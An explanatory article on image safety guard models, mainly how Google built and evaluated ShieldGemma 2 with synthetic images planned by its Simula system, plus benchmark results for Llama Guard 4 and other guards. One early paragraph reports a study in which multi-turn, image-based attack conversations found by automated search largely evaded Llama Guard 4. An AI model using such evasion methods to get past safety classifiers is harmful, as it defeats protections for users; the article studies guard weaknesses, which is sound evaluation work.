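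The absolute scores are much less consistent. Liu and colleagues had measured an F1 of only 41% for Llama Guard 3 Vision on the responses in SPA-VL. Both outside scores fall between Meta's two in-house figures, so neither indicates which of the two is more typical.

*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 4 on two public benchmarks of harmful requests with images. Its recall was 48% on VLGuard and 44% on MM-SafetyBench, close to the 41% in Meta's single-image test. The similarity may be a coincidence, since these benchmarks test how well it judges requests and Meta's results are for judging answers. On VLGuard, almost every item it flagged was harmful, so its main weakness there was missing harmful items.

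The guard did far worse on conversations in which an attacker revealed a harmful aim gradually, over several turns and images. Huang and colleagues found that it flagged 7.7% of the harmful users and 17.1% of the harmful assistants, compared with 60.6% and 64.3% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 mini. These conversations are harder than typical misuse because the researchers built them with an automated search for attacks that worked on other models. Part of the test also falls outside the uses that Meta supports, because the attacker could use pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5.

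## ShieldGemma 2 and its images generated to order

In March 2025, a month before Llama Guard 4, Google released ShieldGemma 2, a guard that supports AI-generated images, which Meta's guards don't. It has 4 billion parameters. Google started from Gemma 3, its open vision-language model, and trained it on a mix of web images and images generated for the purpose. Its predecessor, ShieldGemma 1, judged only text, according to Google's launch post, *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025).

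ShieldGemma 2 only classifies images. It takes one image and one written policy and returns the probability that the image violates the policy, so it would give the image of the kitchen knife the same score whatever its caption.

Google trained the guard on three policies:

| Policy | What an image must not contain | Some of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | Explicit or graphic sexual acts | Pornography, erotic nudity |
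| Dangerous content | Anything that facilitates or encourages activities that could cause real-world harm | Building explosives, promoting terrorism |
| Violence and gore | Shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence | Extreme injury, the moment of death |

These policies permit many alarming pictures, such as a rifle in a museum case, which doesn't encourage harm, or a boxer's cut eyebrow, which isn't gratuitous gore.

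### From a policy to a picture

The *ShieldGemma 2* technical report, published in April 2025, describes how Google generated images for each policy. The team first writes down the policy, its exceptions, the input and output formats, and a few examples. Simula, the system that plans Google's synthetic datasets, then builds trees of attributes. One tree divides broad topics, such as terrorism, into narrower ones. Others cover the people shown, the context, the region and the style of the image, such as pixel art or a vintage photograph.

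The system then writes an image prompt that combines leaves from the different trees. In Google's example, the leaves are terrorism, weapons, social media, Africa and Pointillism, and the prompt is for a Pointillist painting of a gunman firing into a crowded Moroccan market. Imagen, Google's image generator, turns the prompt into a picture.

Only four of the five attributes are recognisable in that prompt. Nothing in it suggests social media, so a leaf in the plan doesn't guarantee a matching feature in the picture. It is also debatable whether the painting violates the dangerous content policy, which Google uses it to illustrate. A scene of people fleeing an attack doesn't obviously encourage one. The violence policy might fit better, but only if the painting is gory enough. A developer who copied the label from the plan could easily mislabel the picture.

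Combining leaves gives a lot of variety from short lists. Google doesn't publish the trees or their sizes, but if there were five trees with 20 leaves each, they would allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. Ten thousand images would cover only 0.3% of these, but if the leaves were chosen at random, each leaf would still appear in about 500 images, and each pair of leaves from two different trees in about 25. Mixing leaves this way helps prevent a classifier from learning shortcuts. If every picture of a weapon were a photograph and every harmless picture a painting, the classifier could learn to tell photographs from paintings instead of recognizing weapons.

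Imagen produced about 10,000 images for each policy, in various shapes and resolutions. The team worked in rounds, assessing the results and then adjusting the model's settings, refining the trees or adding examples.

Google doesn't explain how it got Imagen to draw scenes that image generators usually block or soften. As Imagen's developer, it could have switched off any filters around the model, but the technical report doesn't mention this or give the number of prompts that failed. Even without filters, a generator trained on few graphic images may draw them badly.

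Google's internal test set provides some indirect evidence that Imagen did produce harmful images for each policy. Google made the set with the same pipeline, and 39% of the images for the sexual policy, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence count as violations. These percentages don't show how graphic the images were, and Google may have selected images to reach a useful balance.

### Web images chosen by their captions

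Google took its real images from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion web images with captions. It drew a large random sample, ran a text safety classifier on the captions, and kept each image whose caption had a violation probability above 0.1 in at least one category. It then randomly picked 120,000 of these images.

Four invented captions illustrate what such a filter does:

| Caption | What the picture shows | Caption's score | Kept? |
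|---|---|---|---|
| Gunmen execute prisoners by the roadside | A killing | 0.95 | Yes |
| Blood drive at the town hall | Donors on folding beds | 0.15 | Yes |
| Our trip, day 3 | A fatal road accident | 0.01 | No |
| Sunset over the harbour | A sunset | 0.01 | No |

A threshold of 0.1 lets through many pictures like the one of the blood drive. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, only 15 of every 100 captions that scored 0.15 would describe a violation. Low scores are also probably much more common than high ones, since most web captions are harmless. A random sample of the pictures above 0.1 would then be mostly benign, with captions that mention blood, guns, drugs or bodies.

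The low threshold is helpful because developers struggle to find safe images that resemble harmful ones, and it brings them in. A threshold of 0.9 would have selected mainly captions that describe harm openly. The threshold only selects candidates, and the team labelled the images separately, so a low value doesn't create false labels.

The road accident is a bigger problem. Its caption gives no hint of harm, so the filter drops it, however graphic the picture is. The guard then gets no chance to learn that such a picture is harmful, though it isn't taught that the picture is safe. These omissions may not be random, because people who post pornography or gore on a site that bans it have a reason to give it an innocent caption.

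Google's generated images only partly fill this gap, because each also began as a written description. Harm that people rarely put into words could be scarce in both sources. In its model card, Google describes the data as English only. If that applies to the web captions, the filter would also have left out harmful pictures with captions in other languages.

### How many of the images are generated

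Google generated about 10,000 images for each of three policies, or about 30,000 in total. Adding the 120,000 images from the web gives about 150,000, of which about 20% are generated. The real share is higher, because Google also generated a set of borderline images and doesn't disclose its size.

The training settings give a rough upper limit on the generated share. The team trained for about 4,000 steps on 64 examples at a time, or about 256,000 examples in total. If training used every image at least once, there were at most about 106,000 borderline images, so the generated share was at most 53%. The limit would be higher if the team packed several examples into one.

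Generated images probably made up a larger share of the harmful examples than of the whole set. If the 30,000 ordinary generated images had the same proportions of violations as the internal test set, about 13,800 of them would be harmful. If 10% of the web images were also harmful, they would add 12,000 harmful examples. Generated images would then be 53% of the harmful examples but only 20% of all images. If 5% of the web images were harmful instead, generated images would be 70% of the harmful examples.

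In the 10% case, a generated picture would be more than four times as likely to be harmful as a web picture. The guard could then learn to treat the look of Imagen pictures as a weak sign of harm. The 16,200 harmless generated pictures would limit this shortcut but not remove it. Google could check for it by comparing the guard's false positive rates on harmless photographs and harmless Imagen pictures, but it doesn't report these rates separately.

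### Borderline images from disagreements about text

To find difficult cases, the team generated image prompts that its older text guard, ShieldGemma 1, misclassified. A prompt counted as misclassified if ShieldGemma 1's label differed from that of a much larger rater based on Gemini, Google's main family of models. The team then made images from those prompts.

Either model could flag a prompt that the other accepted. ShieldGemma 1 might flag "a surgeon lifts her bloody gloves away from the patient" while the Gemini rater accepts it, and the resulting picture would be a safe lookalike. ShieldGemma 1 might also accept "a neat diagram of household items wired to a kitchen timer", which the rater flags as bomb-making instructions. That picture would look mild but violate the policy.

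This method saves compute because the team can discard easy prompts before generating any pictures. But a prompt that is difficult as text may produce an easy picture. "A photographer shoots the bride at sunset" could confuse a text classifier, but the photograph would show a woman in a white dress and someone with a camera. The method can also discard prompts that would produce difficult pictures. No text classifier should have trouble with "strawberry jam spilled on a white kitchen floor", but the picture might look like a crime scene.

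To avoid this mismatch, the team could train a first version of ShieldGemma 2, run it on new pictures and keep those it got wrong. Google may have done something similar on a smaller scale. According to the model card, people checked for cases that "eluded the model", which led to improvements between rounds of evaluation. The card gives no numbers, and the technical report doesn't include this step in its account of the borderline set.

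The method also depends on the Gemini rater being right about the prompts where two classifiers disagree. The larger model is probably right more often, but it is most likely to be wrong on these prompts. The technical report doesn't include a human check of the disagreements. It also doesn't specify which size of ShieldGemma 1 the team used. The three sizes range from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and a smaller guard would presumably have made more mistakes to collect.

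### Labels and rationales from Gemini

Gemini 2 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, labelled the training data. The team gave it the detailed policies and a few worked examples, and had it break each decision into a decision tree of smaller questions. For the market painting, the questions might be whether the image shows a weapon, whether anyone is using it, and whether the image encourages such attacks.

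The labels don't come from the prompts, so an image that turns out milder than intended isn't necessarily mislabeled. The violence in the training set would still be less severe than the team had planned.

Google used a model to label images because the model needed only a few examples instead of extensive human annotation, so Google could add or change a policy quickly. But Google doesn't report how often Gemini's labels agreed with human ones. It also didn't include Gemini 2 Flash among the models it tested, so readers can't tell how well the teacher classified images or how much worse the smaller guard is. According to the model card, people also labelled images, but the passage is about evaluation and probably refers to the test data.

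For a random half of the training examples, the correct output was just "Yes" or "No". For the other half, it was a label with a short rationale, which another language model had condensed from Gemini's longer reasoning. The rationales were meant to teach the guard why an image violates a policy as well as whether it does. Google didn't report a version trained without rationales, so their effect is unknown.

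In use, the guard doesn't have to write a rationale. The software reads how likely the model considers "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer, and computes a score:

score = (exp(LL(Yes) / *T*) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes) / *T*) + exp(LL(No) / *T*) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of a word's likelihood, *T* controls how extreme the scores are, and α pulls them towards 0.5. If the model gives "Yes" a likelihood of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, then with *T* = 1 and α = 0 the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 changes the score to 0.7 / 1.0, or 0.70.

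Each request covers one policy, so checking an image against all three takes three requests. Google recommends caching the unchanged part of the input, including the image, to avoid most of the repeated work.

### What the borderline images changed

Google trained a second version of the guard without the borderline set and tested both versions on its internal benchmark, which has about 500 images per policy. The last column below gives the estimated number of false alarms, calculated from the published precision, recall and share of violations.

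| Policy | Borderline images in training? | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safe images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Yes | 87.6 | 89.7 | 88.6 | about 25 of 305 |
| Sexual | No | 85.9 | 91.4 | 88.6 | about 29 of 305 |
| Danger | Yes | 95.6 | 91.9 | 93.7 | about 14 of 165 |
| Danger | No | 91.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 | about 27 of 165 |
| Violence | Yes | 80.3 | 90.4 | 85.0 | about 35 of 340 |
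| Violence | No | 76.1 | 89.6 | 82.3 | about 45 of 340 |

The borderline images raised F1 by 2.4 points for danger and 2.7 for violence, and made no difference for sexual content. (The danger gain is 2.6 in the technical report's text, but the scores in its table are 93.7 and 91.3.) Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms, which roughly halved for danger. Recall rose by a point or less for danger and violence, and fell by 1.7 points for sexual content. The safe lookalikes in the set therefore seem to have helped more than the mild-looking violations.

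These are small differences on a small test. For violence, the improvement was about ten fewer false alarms and one more violent image caught. Google gives no margins of error and doesn't report repeating the training, though results can vary from one training run to the next. It also doesn't mention testing the same number of ordinary images in place of the borderline ones, so some of the gain might come from having more generated images of any kind.

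The ablation also can't show what the web images or the generated images each contributed, because Google didn't report results for a guard trained only on web images or only on generated ones. It shows only that adding one kind of generated image to a training set that already had both sources probably helped a little.

### A test from the same pipeline

The internal benchmark favours ShieldGemma 2, because Google made its images with the same pipeline as the generated training images. Google doesn't say whether it reserved any topics or styles for the test. The benchmark also seems to contain no photographs, although most of the guard's training images came from the web.

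Google compared its guard with Gemma 3 without guard training, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and LlavaGuard, an open image guard from academic researchers. The F1 scores below are for Google's own policies. The second column gives the score of a guard that flags every image.

| Policy | Flagging everything | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 56.1 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
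| Danger | 80.2 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Violence | 48.5 | 85.0 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

The danger score is the highest, but flagging every danger image would already score 80.2 because two thirds of them are violations. The comparison with Gemma 3 is more useful because it isolates the effect of training, which added between 5 and 10 points on these images.

GPT-4o mini did well on danger but poorly on violence, where it caught every violation and wrongly flagged about 70% of the safe images. It may have treated any violence as a violation, while Google's policy covers only the shocking or gratuitous kind. ShieldGemma 2 had thousands of examples to learn that distinction from.

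Google also chose the best cut-off for ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3 but not for the other two models. ShieldGemma 2's F1 fell by only 0.8% when the team used its plain "Yes" and "No" answers instead, but the other two models might have gained more from a better cut-off.

LlavaGuard's results depend heavily on the setup. In the danger category, it had 100% recall and 67.0% precision with its original policy, the same as if it had flagged every image. With Google's policy, it had 89.6% recall and 82.3% precision. Google's model card lists a third result for this category, 47.2% recall and an F1 of 55.7, with no explanation for the difference.

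### UnsafeBench with new labels

For an outside test, Google used UnsafeBench, a public benchmark of photographs and generated images in 11 categories of unsafe content. The team kept only images from categories close to its own policies and relabelled them, changing many from unsafe to safe. The final set had 603 images.

Relabelling is reasonable in principle, because UnsafeBench's sexual category includes pictures that Google's policy permits as not explicit, and a guard that lets them through is following that policy. But the guard's developer also decided which answers were correct, and the technical report doesn't specify whether people or a model made the new labels. The report is also inconsistent about which images the team used for danger. The main text mentions the self-harm category, while the appendix examples come from the illegal activity category.

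Google reported only false positive rates for danger and violence because so few violations remained in those categories. The table below shows these rates in place of F1, and lower is better in those two rows.

| Policy and measure | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, F1 | 64.2 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 42.1 |
| Danger, false positive rate | 11.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 31.4 |
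| Violence, false positive rate | 4.1 | 42.7 | 37.5 | 59.9 |

The most impressive result is for violence, where Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 43% of the safe images before training and ShieldGemma 2 flagged 4%. The test included photographs and did not come from Google's pipeline, so the guard must have learned something that carries over to other images. But a guard can also get a low false positive rate by flagging very little, and Google gives no recall for violence.

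Training nearly doubled the false positive rate for the danger category. Google points out that ShieldGemma 2 caught all the dangerous images, while Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini each caught 80%. The set has so few violations that the difference could be a single image, since 80% is four out of five.

### Why 88.6 and 64.2 aren't comparable

ShieldGemma 2, which was trained partly on generated images, had an F1 for sexual content of 88.6 on the internal benchmark and 64.2 on UnsafeBench. These two scores are not enough to conclude that the model performs 24 points worse on real images.

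One reason is that F1 depends on how common violations are. They made up 39% of the internal set, and Google doesn't give their share of the relabelled one. The internal results imply a false positive rate of about 8.1%. If both this rate and the recall of 89.7% stayed the same, F1 would fall to 64.2 in a test set with the following share of violations, *h*:

- An F1 of 64.2 with a recall of 89.7% requires a precision of about 50%.
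- At 50% precision, there are as many false alarms as correct flags, so 0.897 × *h* = 0.081 × (1 − *h*).
- This gives *h* ≈ 0.083.

The guard could have been equally good on both sets if about 8% of the relabelled sexual images were violations. The relabelling removed many positives, but without a published count we can't tell whether it brought the share that low. If the share was higher, the guard did worse on UnsafeBench.

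Even a real drop wouldn't show that photographs caused it, because UnsafeBench also has generated images and Google didn't separate the two. The guard could have scored lower because of unfamiliar image generators, scenes missing from Google's trees, or labels applied differently. Comparing the guard with Gemma 3 avoids some of these problems, because both models classified the same images. ShieldGemma 2's F1 on sexual content was 6 points higher than Gemma 3's on the internal set and 14 points higher on UnsafeBench, so the benefit of training was not confined to Google's own pictures.

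### Outside tests with the original labels

*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 76.7 for ShieldGemma 2 on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, using the original labels. That is 12 points above Google's figure, but the result is less useful, because the published precision of 65.0% and recall of 93.6% imply that the guard also flagged about 93% of the safe images. Flagging every image would have scored 78.6, since 683 of them were unsafe.

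It is surprising that a guard with a relatively narrow policy flagged nearly everything. Under the original labels, it should have missed suggestive pictures that Google permits. The cut-off or the policy wording may have been unsuitable. The researchers used default settings and suggest that differences in these could explain the gap between their figure and Google's.

Panchal and colleagues' results also contain an error or an unexplained change of setup. Their recall on the full set implies that ShieldGemma 2 missed about 44 harmful images, but their recall on a subset of 257 of the same images implies 93 misses. The two figures can't come from the same run. The team sells a competing product and acknowledges the conflict of interest, so its results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

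*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) reports a much lower F1 of 47.3 for ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench. Its comparison isn't limited to sexual images, and Google didn't train the guard for several of the benchmark's categories, such as spam and political content. The guard has published F1 scores of 47.3, 64.2 and 76.7 on UnsafeBench. They differ because the researchers used different images, labels and settings, so none of them is its general score on the benchmark.

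### Many pictures but only three policies

Google presents ShieldGemma 2 as a guard that accepts a user's own policy. The technical report says the team trained it on only the original three policies, and the model card warns that it is highly sensitive to how a policy is worded. Song and colleagues tested how well models apply different policies to the same image. For example, a medical policy might permit a nude figure that a family policy would block.

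They counted a model as correct on such a pair only if it got both policies right, and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 100. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing would score about 25. ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5, so it almost never changed its verdict when it should have. Its overall accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

The test put ShieldGemma 2 at a disadvantage, because each prompt contained seven policies and Google had trained it to apply one at a time. But its training data also did little to make it sensitive to a policy's wording. In training, it could do well by identifying which of three familiar policies was in the prompt and applying what it had learned that policy prohibits. To make it depend on the wording, Google would have needed examples in which a small change to the policy text reversed an image's label.

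Song and colleagues trained their own guard on such pairs. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.1, while the general model they built it from scored 4.8. They trained it on 2,945 images, far fewer than Google used, paired with many different policies. The same researchers created the benchmark, which probably favours their guard, but the guard also scored 70.4 on the part of the benchmark that used policies kept out of training.

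Mistral, a French AI company, also varied the text. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe unsafe images as hard to obtain and note that a language model can't simply generate them, as it can unsafe text. They don't discuss using an image generator. They combined existing moderation datasets with general photo collections, which supplied safe examples, and had a language model write about 2,000 questions to ask about the images. About 30% of the questions were reversed, for example to ask whether an image is safe from violence.

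This produced about 4.5 million examples that include images. Mistral's guard averaged an F1 of 83.8 on three image benchmarks, ahead of every other guard tested, including ShieldGemma 2. It had 3 billion parameters, so its lead didn't come from size. A developer can therefore build a strong image guard without images generated to order. But the two guards also differ in their base models, their policies and the amount of text in their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of Google's generated images.

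The ordinary photographs of dogs and bicycles in Mistral's general collections are safe but rarely borderline. Google's method was meant to address this weakness by generating borderline images to order, such as a bloody surgical glove or a film prop. Mistral compensated by asking near-miss questions about its images, such as whether a picture of one kind of harm shows a related kind. A guard trained on these questions learns to distinguish two categories of harm, but not to tell a wound from stage make-up.

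### No successor yet

At the launch, Kurniawan and colleagues wrote that Google would explore smaller versions, more areas of harm, and alignment with the MLCommons taxonomy, which Meta's guards already use. As of August 2026, none of these had appeared in Google's public models. Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation listed only ShieldGemma 1 and 2, and ShieldGemma 2 still came in one size.

Google announced *Gemma 4* (2026) in April, but its image guard is still a version of Gemma 3. To repeat the training on Gemma 4, a developer would need a new dataset, because Google links to the guard's weights but not to the generated images, the images it selected from WebLI or Gemini's labels.

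## Simula, the system that plans Google's synthetic datasets

The attribute trees used for ShieldGemma 2's generated images came from Simula, a Google system that plans a whole dataset before generating any of it. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2025) introduced Simula in *Orchestrating Synthetic Data with Reasoning*, the workshop paper that the ShieldGemma 2 report cites. The same five researchers give a fuller account in a journal paper, *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026).

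Simula has a language model map out a subject first and then sample from the map. Without that first step, a developer who asked a model for 10,000 image prompts about violence would probably get many about gunmen and fistfights. Simula needs only a written description of the dataset and no example items, so it suits categories of harm where real examples are scarce.

### Growing the trees

The model first splits the description into factors, which are the ways in which items should differ. For a violence policy, these might be the cause of the injury, the setting and the style of the picture. It then expands each factor into a taxonomy, one level at a time:

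1. The model receives a node with its ancestors and siblings, and proposes child nodes. It does this several times, and Simula pools the proposals to catch unusual ones.
2. In a separate call, the model criticises the pooled list and adds, removes, merges or edits nodes.
3. After each level, the model can write a plan for the next one, so that all the branches have a similar level of detail.

Under "cause of injury", the model might propose weapons, traffic and machinery, and the critic might add animals. Without that addition, the plan would omit dog bites. Omissions near the root are the most harmful because everything below the missing node is lost too.

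Davidson and colleagues measured these omissions by comparing generated trees with six published taxonomies, two of which cover harm. A critic model judged which nodes were good and which had an equivalent in the other tree. The paper defines four measures:

- completeness = good expert nodes with a generated equivalent / all good expert nodes
- soundness = good generated nodes / all generated nodes
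- novelty = good generated nodes with no expert equivalent / all good expert nodes
- coverage = completeness + novelty

| Expert taxonomy | Method | Completeness | Soundness | Novelty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online harmful content | Simula | 0.749 | 0.980 | 0.865 | 1.614 |
| Online harmful content | Direct prompt | 0.588 | 0.957 | 0.412 | 1.000 |
| Risks of language models | Simula | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.267 | 1.134 |
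| Risks of language models | Direct prompt | 0.467 | 1.000 | 0.367 | 0.834 |

Simula missed a quarter of the experts' nodes for online harm, even though its coverage score was 1.614. The score exceeded 1 because it also counted the new nodes Simula added. Completeness matters more than coverage for a guard, because extra kinds of harassment can't make up for a missing branch on self-harm. The scores may also be too high, since the generator and the judge came from the same model family.

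### From a combination to a finished item

Once the trees are ready, Simula repeats these steps until the dataset has the required number of items:

1. Sample one combination of nodes, following a strategy that sets which trees to combine and how often.
2. Write several different scenarios for that combination and pick one at random.
3. With probability *c*, rewrite the scenario to make it harder.
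4. Generate the item.
5. Ask a critic whether the item fits the scenario. If it doesn't, revise it using the critic's explanation and check again, up to a fixed number of times.
6. Keep the item if it passes and discard it otherwise.

Suppose the combination is a dog bite, a playground and a phone photograph. One scenario could be a parent photographing tooth marks for an insurance claim, and another could be a man dragging a dog away from someone on the ground. The model writes the scenarios in a single call because separate calls tend to produce near-copies. A harder version of the first scenario might show the tooth marks in poor light, half covered by a sleeve.

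Simula runs an extra check on items that have a right answer, such as a label. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper on detecting malicious computer commands, describes the check. In separate prompts, a model answers whether the item is a plausible example of its label and whether it is *not* a plausible example. Simula keeps the item only if both answers imply that it is plausible. Using both questions helps catch models' tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, because answering yes to both is a contradiction.

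The benefit depends on how well the critic separates right labels from wrong ones. If a share *g* of the labels is right, and the critic accepts right labels with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, then

accuracy after filtering = *g* × *a* / (*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*)

With invented values of 80% for *g*, 95% for *a* and 40% for *b*, the critic keeps 84% of the items, and about 90% of those have the right label.

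The critic also rejects good items. On college-level science and maths questions in English, the model's answers were right for 89% of the questions that the critic accepted and 67% of those it rejected (about 16 of 24). On a separate set of maths problems, the rejected items had higher difficulty scores than the accepted ones, even among problems that people had rated equally hard. If the same happened with safety labels, the filter would tend to remove correctly labelled borderline examples, which a guard particularly needs. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this.

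Google may not have used every step of Simula for ShieldGemma 2. The *ShieldGemma 2* report doesn't mention the harder rewrites or the two-question check, and it describes validating label quality only for the internal test set.

### How much of the plan 10,000 images can cover

If the trees allow *V* combinations, a dataset of *N* items can cover at most a fraction *N*/*V* of them, or all of them if *N* is at least *V*. In the journal paper's example of 200 combinations, 100 items can cover half of them, and 800 items allow four scenarios for each combination.

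Image datasets are usually far from full coverage. Suppose a developer has five trees, with 25 topics, 20 settings, 20 groups of people, 8 regions and 5 styles:

25 × 20 × 20 × 8 × 5 = 400,000 combinations

10,000 / 400,000 = 2.5%

The guard would be trained on at most one combination in 40, and the sampling rule determines which ones. If the developer samples every leaf equally often, each topic gets about 400 images, but each combination of topic, setting and group of people gets only one on average. Because the draws are random, about 37% of these three-way combinations would get no image.

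The developer can also favour some topics. Suppose five of the 25 topics are harmless lookalikes, such as surgery and film make-up. Equal sampling gives them 2,000 images in total. A strategy that reserves half the dataset for lookalikes gives them 5,000 and cuts each violent topic from 400 images to 250. Both datasets have the same 2.5% ceiling, but the second would probably produce a guard with fewer false alarms and less training on unusual violence. Google hasn't published the strategies or weights it used for ShieldGemma 2.

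Davidson and colleagues also define a measure for datasets that already exist, which they call level ratio coverage. A model assigns each item to the most relevant node of a taxonomy, and then, for each level of the tree,

level ratio coverage = nodes at that level with at least one item / all nodes at that level

If a tree has 5 broad causes of injury and 50 specific ones, a photo collection might cover all 5 but only 20 of the 50. Its coverage would be 100% at the first level and 40% at the second, and the developer could use the 30 empty nodes to decide what to collect or generate next. But the measure counts a node with one picture the same as a node with 500, and it leaves out any harm that isn't in the tree.

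Simula's datasets almost always covered more of the taxonomies than real datasets did. The comparison favored Simula, because only Simula had sampled its items from generated taxonomies.

For images, the dataset's coverage can also differ from the plan's. Google's market painting, for example, was missing the social media leaf. A developer would therefore have to assign the finished pictures, not just their prompts, to nodes.

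### Rating difficulty like chess players

Simula measures complexity by comparing items with each other. A model scores small batches of items, and each item appears in several batches. Simula then treats every pair in a batch as a game that the item with the higher score wins, and calculates Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the standard version of Elo, the expected chance that item A beats item B is

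1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. An item rated 400 points above another should therefore win about 10 times out of 11. Each item ends up with an average raw score and an Elo rating. Davidson and colleagues recommend batches of five, with each item in five batches, which works out at one model call per item.

The ratings rose with human difficulty levels on the maths problems. They were much worse at predicting which exam questions the model itself would get wrong. When a question the model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the wrongly answered question had the higher complexity rating about 64% of the time in English and 57% in Nepali, where guessing would give 50%. The model can therefore still correctly answer an item that it rates as complex. A developer who wants images that fool a guard would still have to run the guard on them.

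### Five experiments with text

To test whether this planning produces better training data, Davidson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher to generate the data and trained Gemma 3 4B, the student, on it. The student is the same size as ShieldGemma 2 and from the same model family. They generated up to 512,000 items in each of five domains and repeated every training run with ten random seeds.

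| Domain | Share the critic rejected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on cyber threats | 2% | The least complex items brought almost no improvement as the dataset grew |
| Classifying software vulnerabilities | 9% | The student rose from 40% to 65% accuracy and levelled off at about 128,000 items; the teacher had 70% |
| Grade-school maths | 9% | The student reached 75% and was still improving; the teacher had 88% |
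| Maths, physics and computing exams in three languages | 3% | The critic significantly improved accuracy |
| Law exams | 61% | Only the least complex items brought improvement as the dataset grew |

The full system achieved the best result in every domain. The simplest version, which sampled only the top level of each tree and skipped the scenarios and critics, improved least as the datasets grew. Neither detailed trees nor varied scenarios worked reliably alone. Detailed trees without scenarios did no better than the simplest version on law, and scenarios without detailed trees did badly on small vulnerability datasets. The full system needs up to five times as many model calls per item. The researchers argue that the extra calls are worthwhile because training costs much more than generation, so a smaller, better dataset saves money overall.

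To isolate the effect of complexity, the team split the full system's datasets by Elo rating, taking the bottom 40% and the top 40% within each node so that both groups covered the same subjects. In maths, the more complex group gave 10% higher accuracy at 64,000 items. The main warning comes from the law exams, where adding more of the complex data didn't help.

The likely reason is that the teacher was bad at law. It answered only 57% of the real exam questions correctly, so its answers to its own complicated questions were probably often wrong. This would also explain why the critic rejected 61% of the items, so Simula had to generate at least 1.3 million to keep 512,000. But this explanation is the researchers' hypothesis, and they didn't repeat the law experiment with a stronger teacher.

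A vision guard could have the same problem. Generating more ambiguous images helps only if the labelling model can judge them accurately, so a developer should first compare the model's labels with careful human labels on a sample of difficult images.

### No controlled test on a vision guard

All the experiments in the journal paper used text. Davidson and colleagues see no reason why Simula wouldn't work for other kinds of data, but leave testing this to future work. The comparison of harm taxonomies tested only the trees, not any safety labels.

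Google has used Simula in one published experiment with images, which was not about safety. In *MapTrace*, Panagopoulou, Purohit and colleagues (2025) used Simula with Imagen 4 to make 4,000 maps of places such as zoos and shopping malls, then computed 23,000 routes across them. They trained models on these routes and tested the models on 96 real maps. The route error of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 1.29 to 0.87, and the share of usable routes from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 rose from 88.3% to 94.7%.

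This shows that training on generated pictures can help with real ones. But real visitor maps are drawings too, so they probably differ less from generated images than photographs of violence do. The task was also simpler than judging whether a wound is gratuitous, which no algorithm can do, because an algorithm could calculate the shortest route. Even so, the critic that checked routes was right in only 76% of 120 audited cases. The researchers also didn't compare Simula with another way of planning the maps.

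Momeni and colleagues tested Simula on a task closer to safety labeling, but with text. They used it to generate computer commands labeled malicious or benign, then trained a small classifier on them. They tested the classifier on a year of real security investigations, including harmless commands that closely resembled attacks. For one type of attack, the best F1 was 0.83 with 100 generated examples, 0.93 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 20,000. A dataset that an expert had spent several days collecting by hand gave 0.88.

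The generated examples therefore transferred well to real cases. The comparison with the expert's handmade set is less clear, because only 70 of its 3,570 examples were malicious, while half of each generated set was. Some of Simula's lead could come from having more malicious examples rather than better-planned ones.

ShieldGemma 2 is the only published case that combines Simula, images and safety labels, and Google's only ablation there removed the borderline images but kept Simula. No published evidence therefore shows that Simula's planning makes a vision guard better than a simpler method would. Google could test this by generating 10,000 images from Simula's prompts and 10,000 from a plain request for varied prompts, labelling both sets the same way, training a guard on each set and comparing the two guards on photographs.

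### Google's statement about Gemini's safety classifiers

Google uses Simula for much more than ShieldGemma 2. Davidson and Harkous (2026) wrote in *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world*, a post on Google's research blog dated 16 April 2026, that Simula provides "the primary synthetic data backbone" for Gemini's safety classifiers, both on users' devices and on Google's servers. They say it also has a role in scam detection for Android calls and spam filtering in Google Messages.

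The post doesn't specify how many classifiers this covers, whether they judge text, images or both, or who or what labelled the data. It also gives no dataset sizes or test results. The word "primary" applies only to the synthetic data, so the statement would still be true if 95% of a classifier's training data were real and Simula had generated most of the other 5%.

Davidson and Harkous also call Simula a key enabler for "ShieldGemma" without giving a version. The claim fits ShieldGemma 2, whose report cites the workshop paper, but is harder to confirm for ShieldGemma 1, the text guard from 2024. In the ShieldGemma 1 technical report, Google credits an earlier method, AART, for the raw data and describes a step in which a critic model suggested more varied and more difficult examples. That step resembles Simula, but the report doesn't mention Simula by name. Three human raters labelled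 each example in ShieldGemma 1's mostly synthetic dataset.

Google has also used a different kind of synthetic data for on-device safety classifiers. *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, May 2024) describes one approach. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a model or its output won't reveal details of any one person's data. The 2026 post doesn't say whether Simula replaced or supplements this approach, or indicate that any of Gemini's classifiers trained on generated images.

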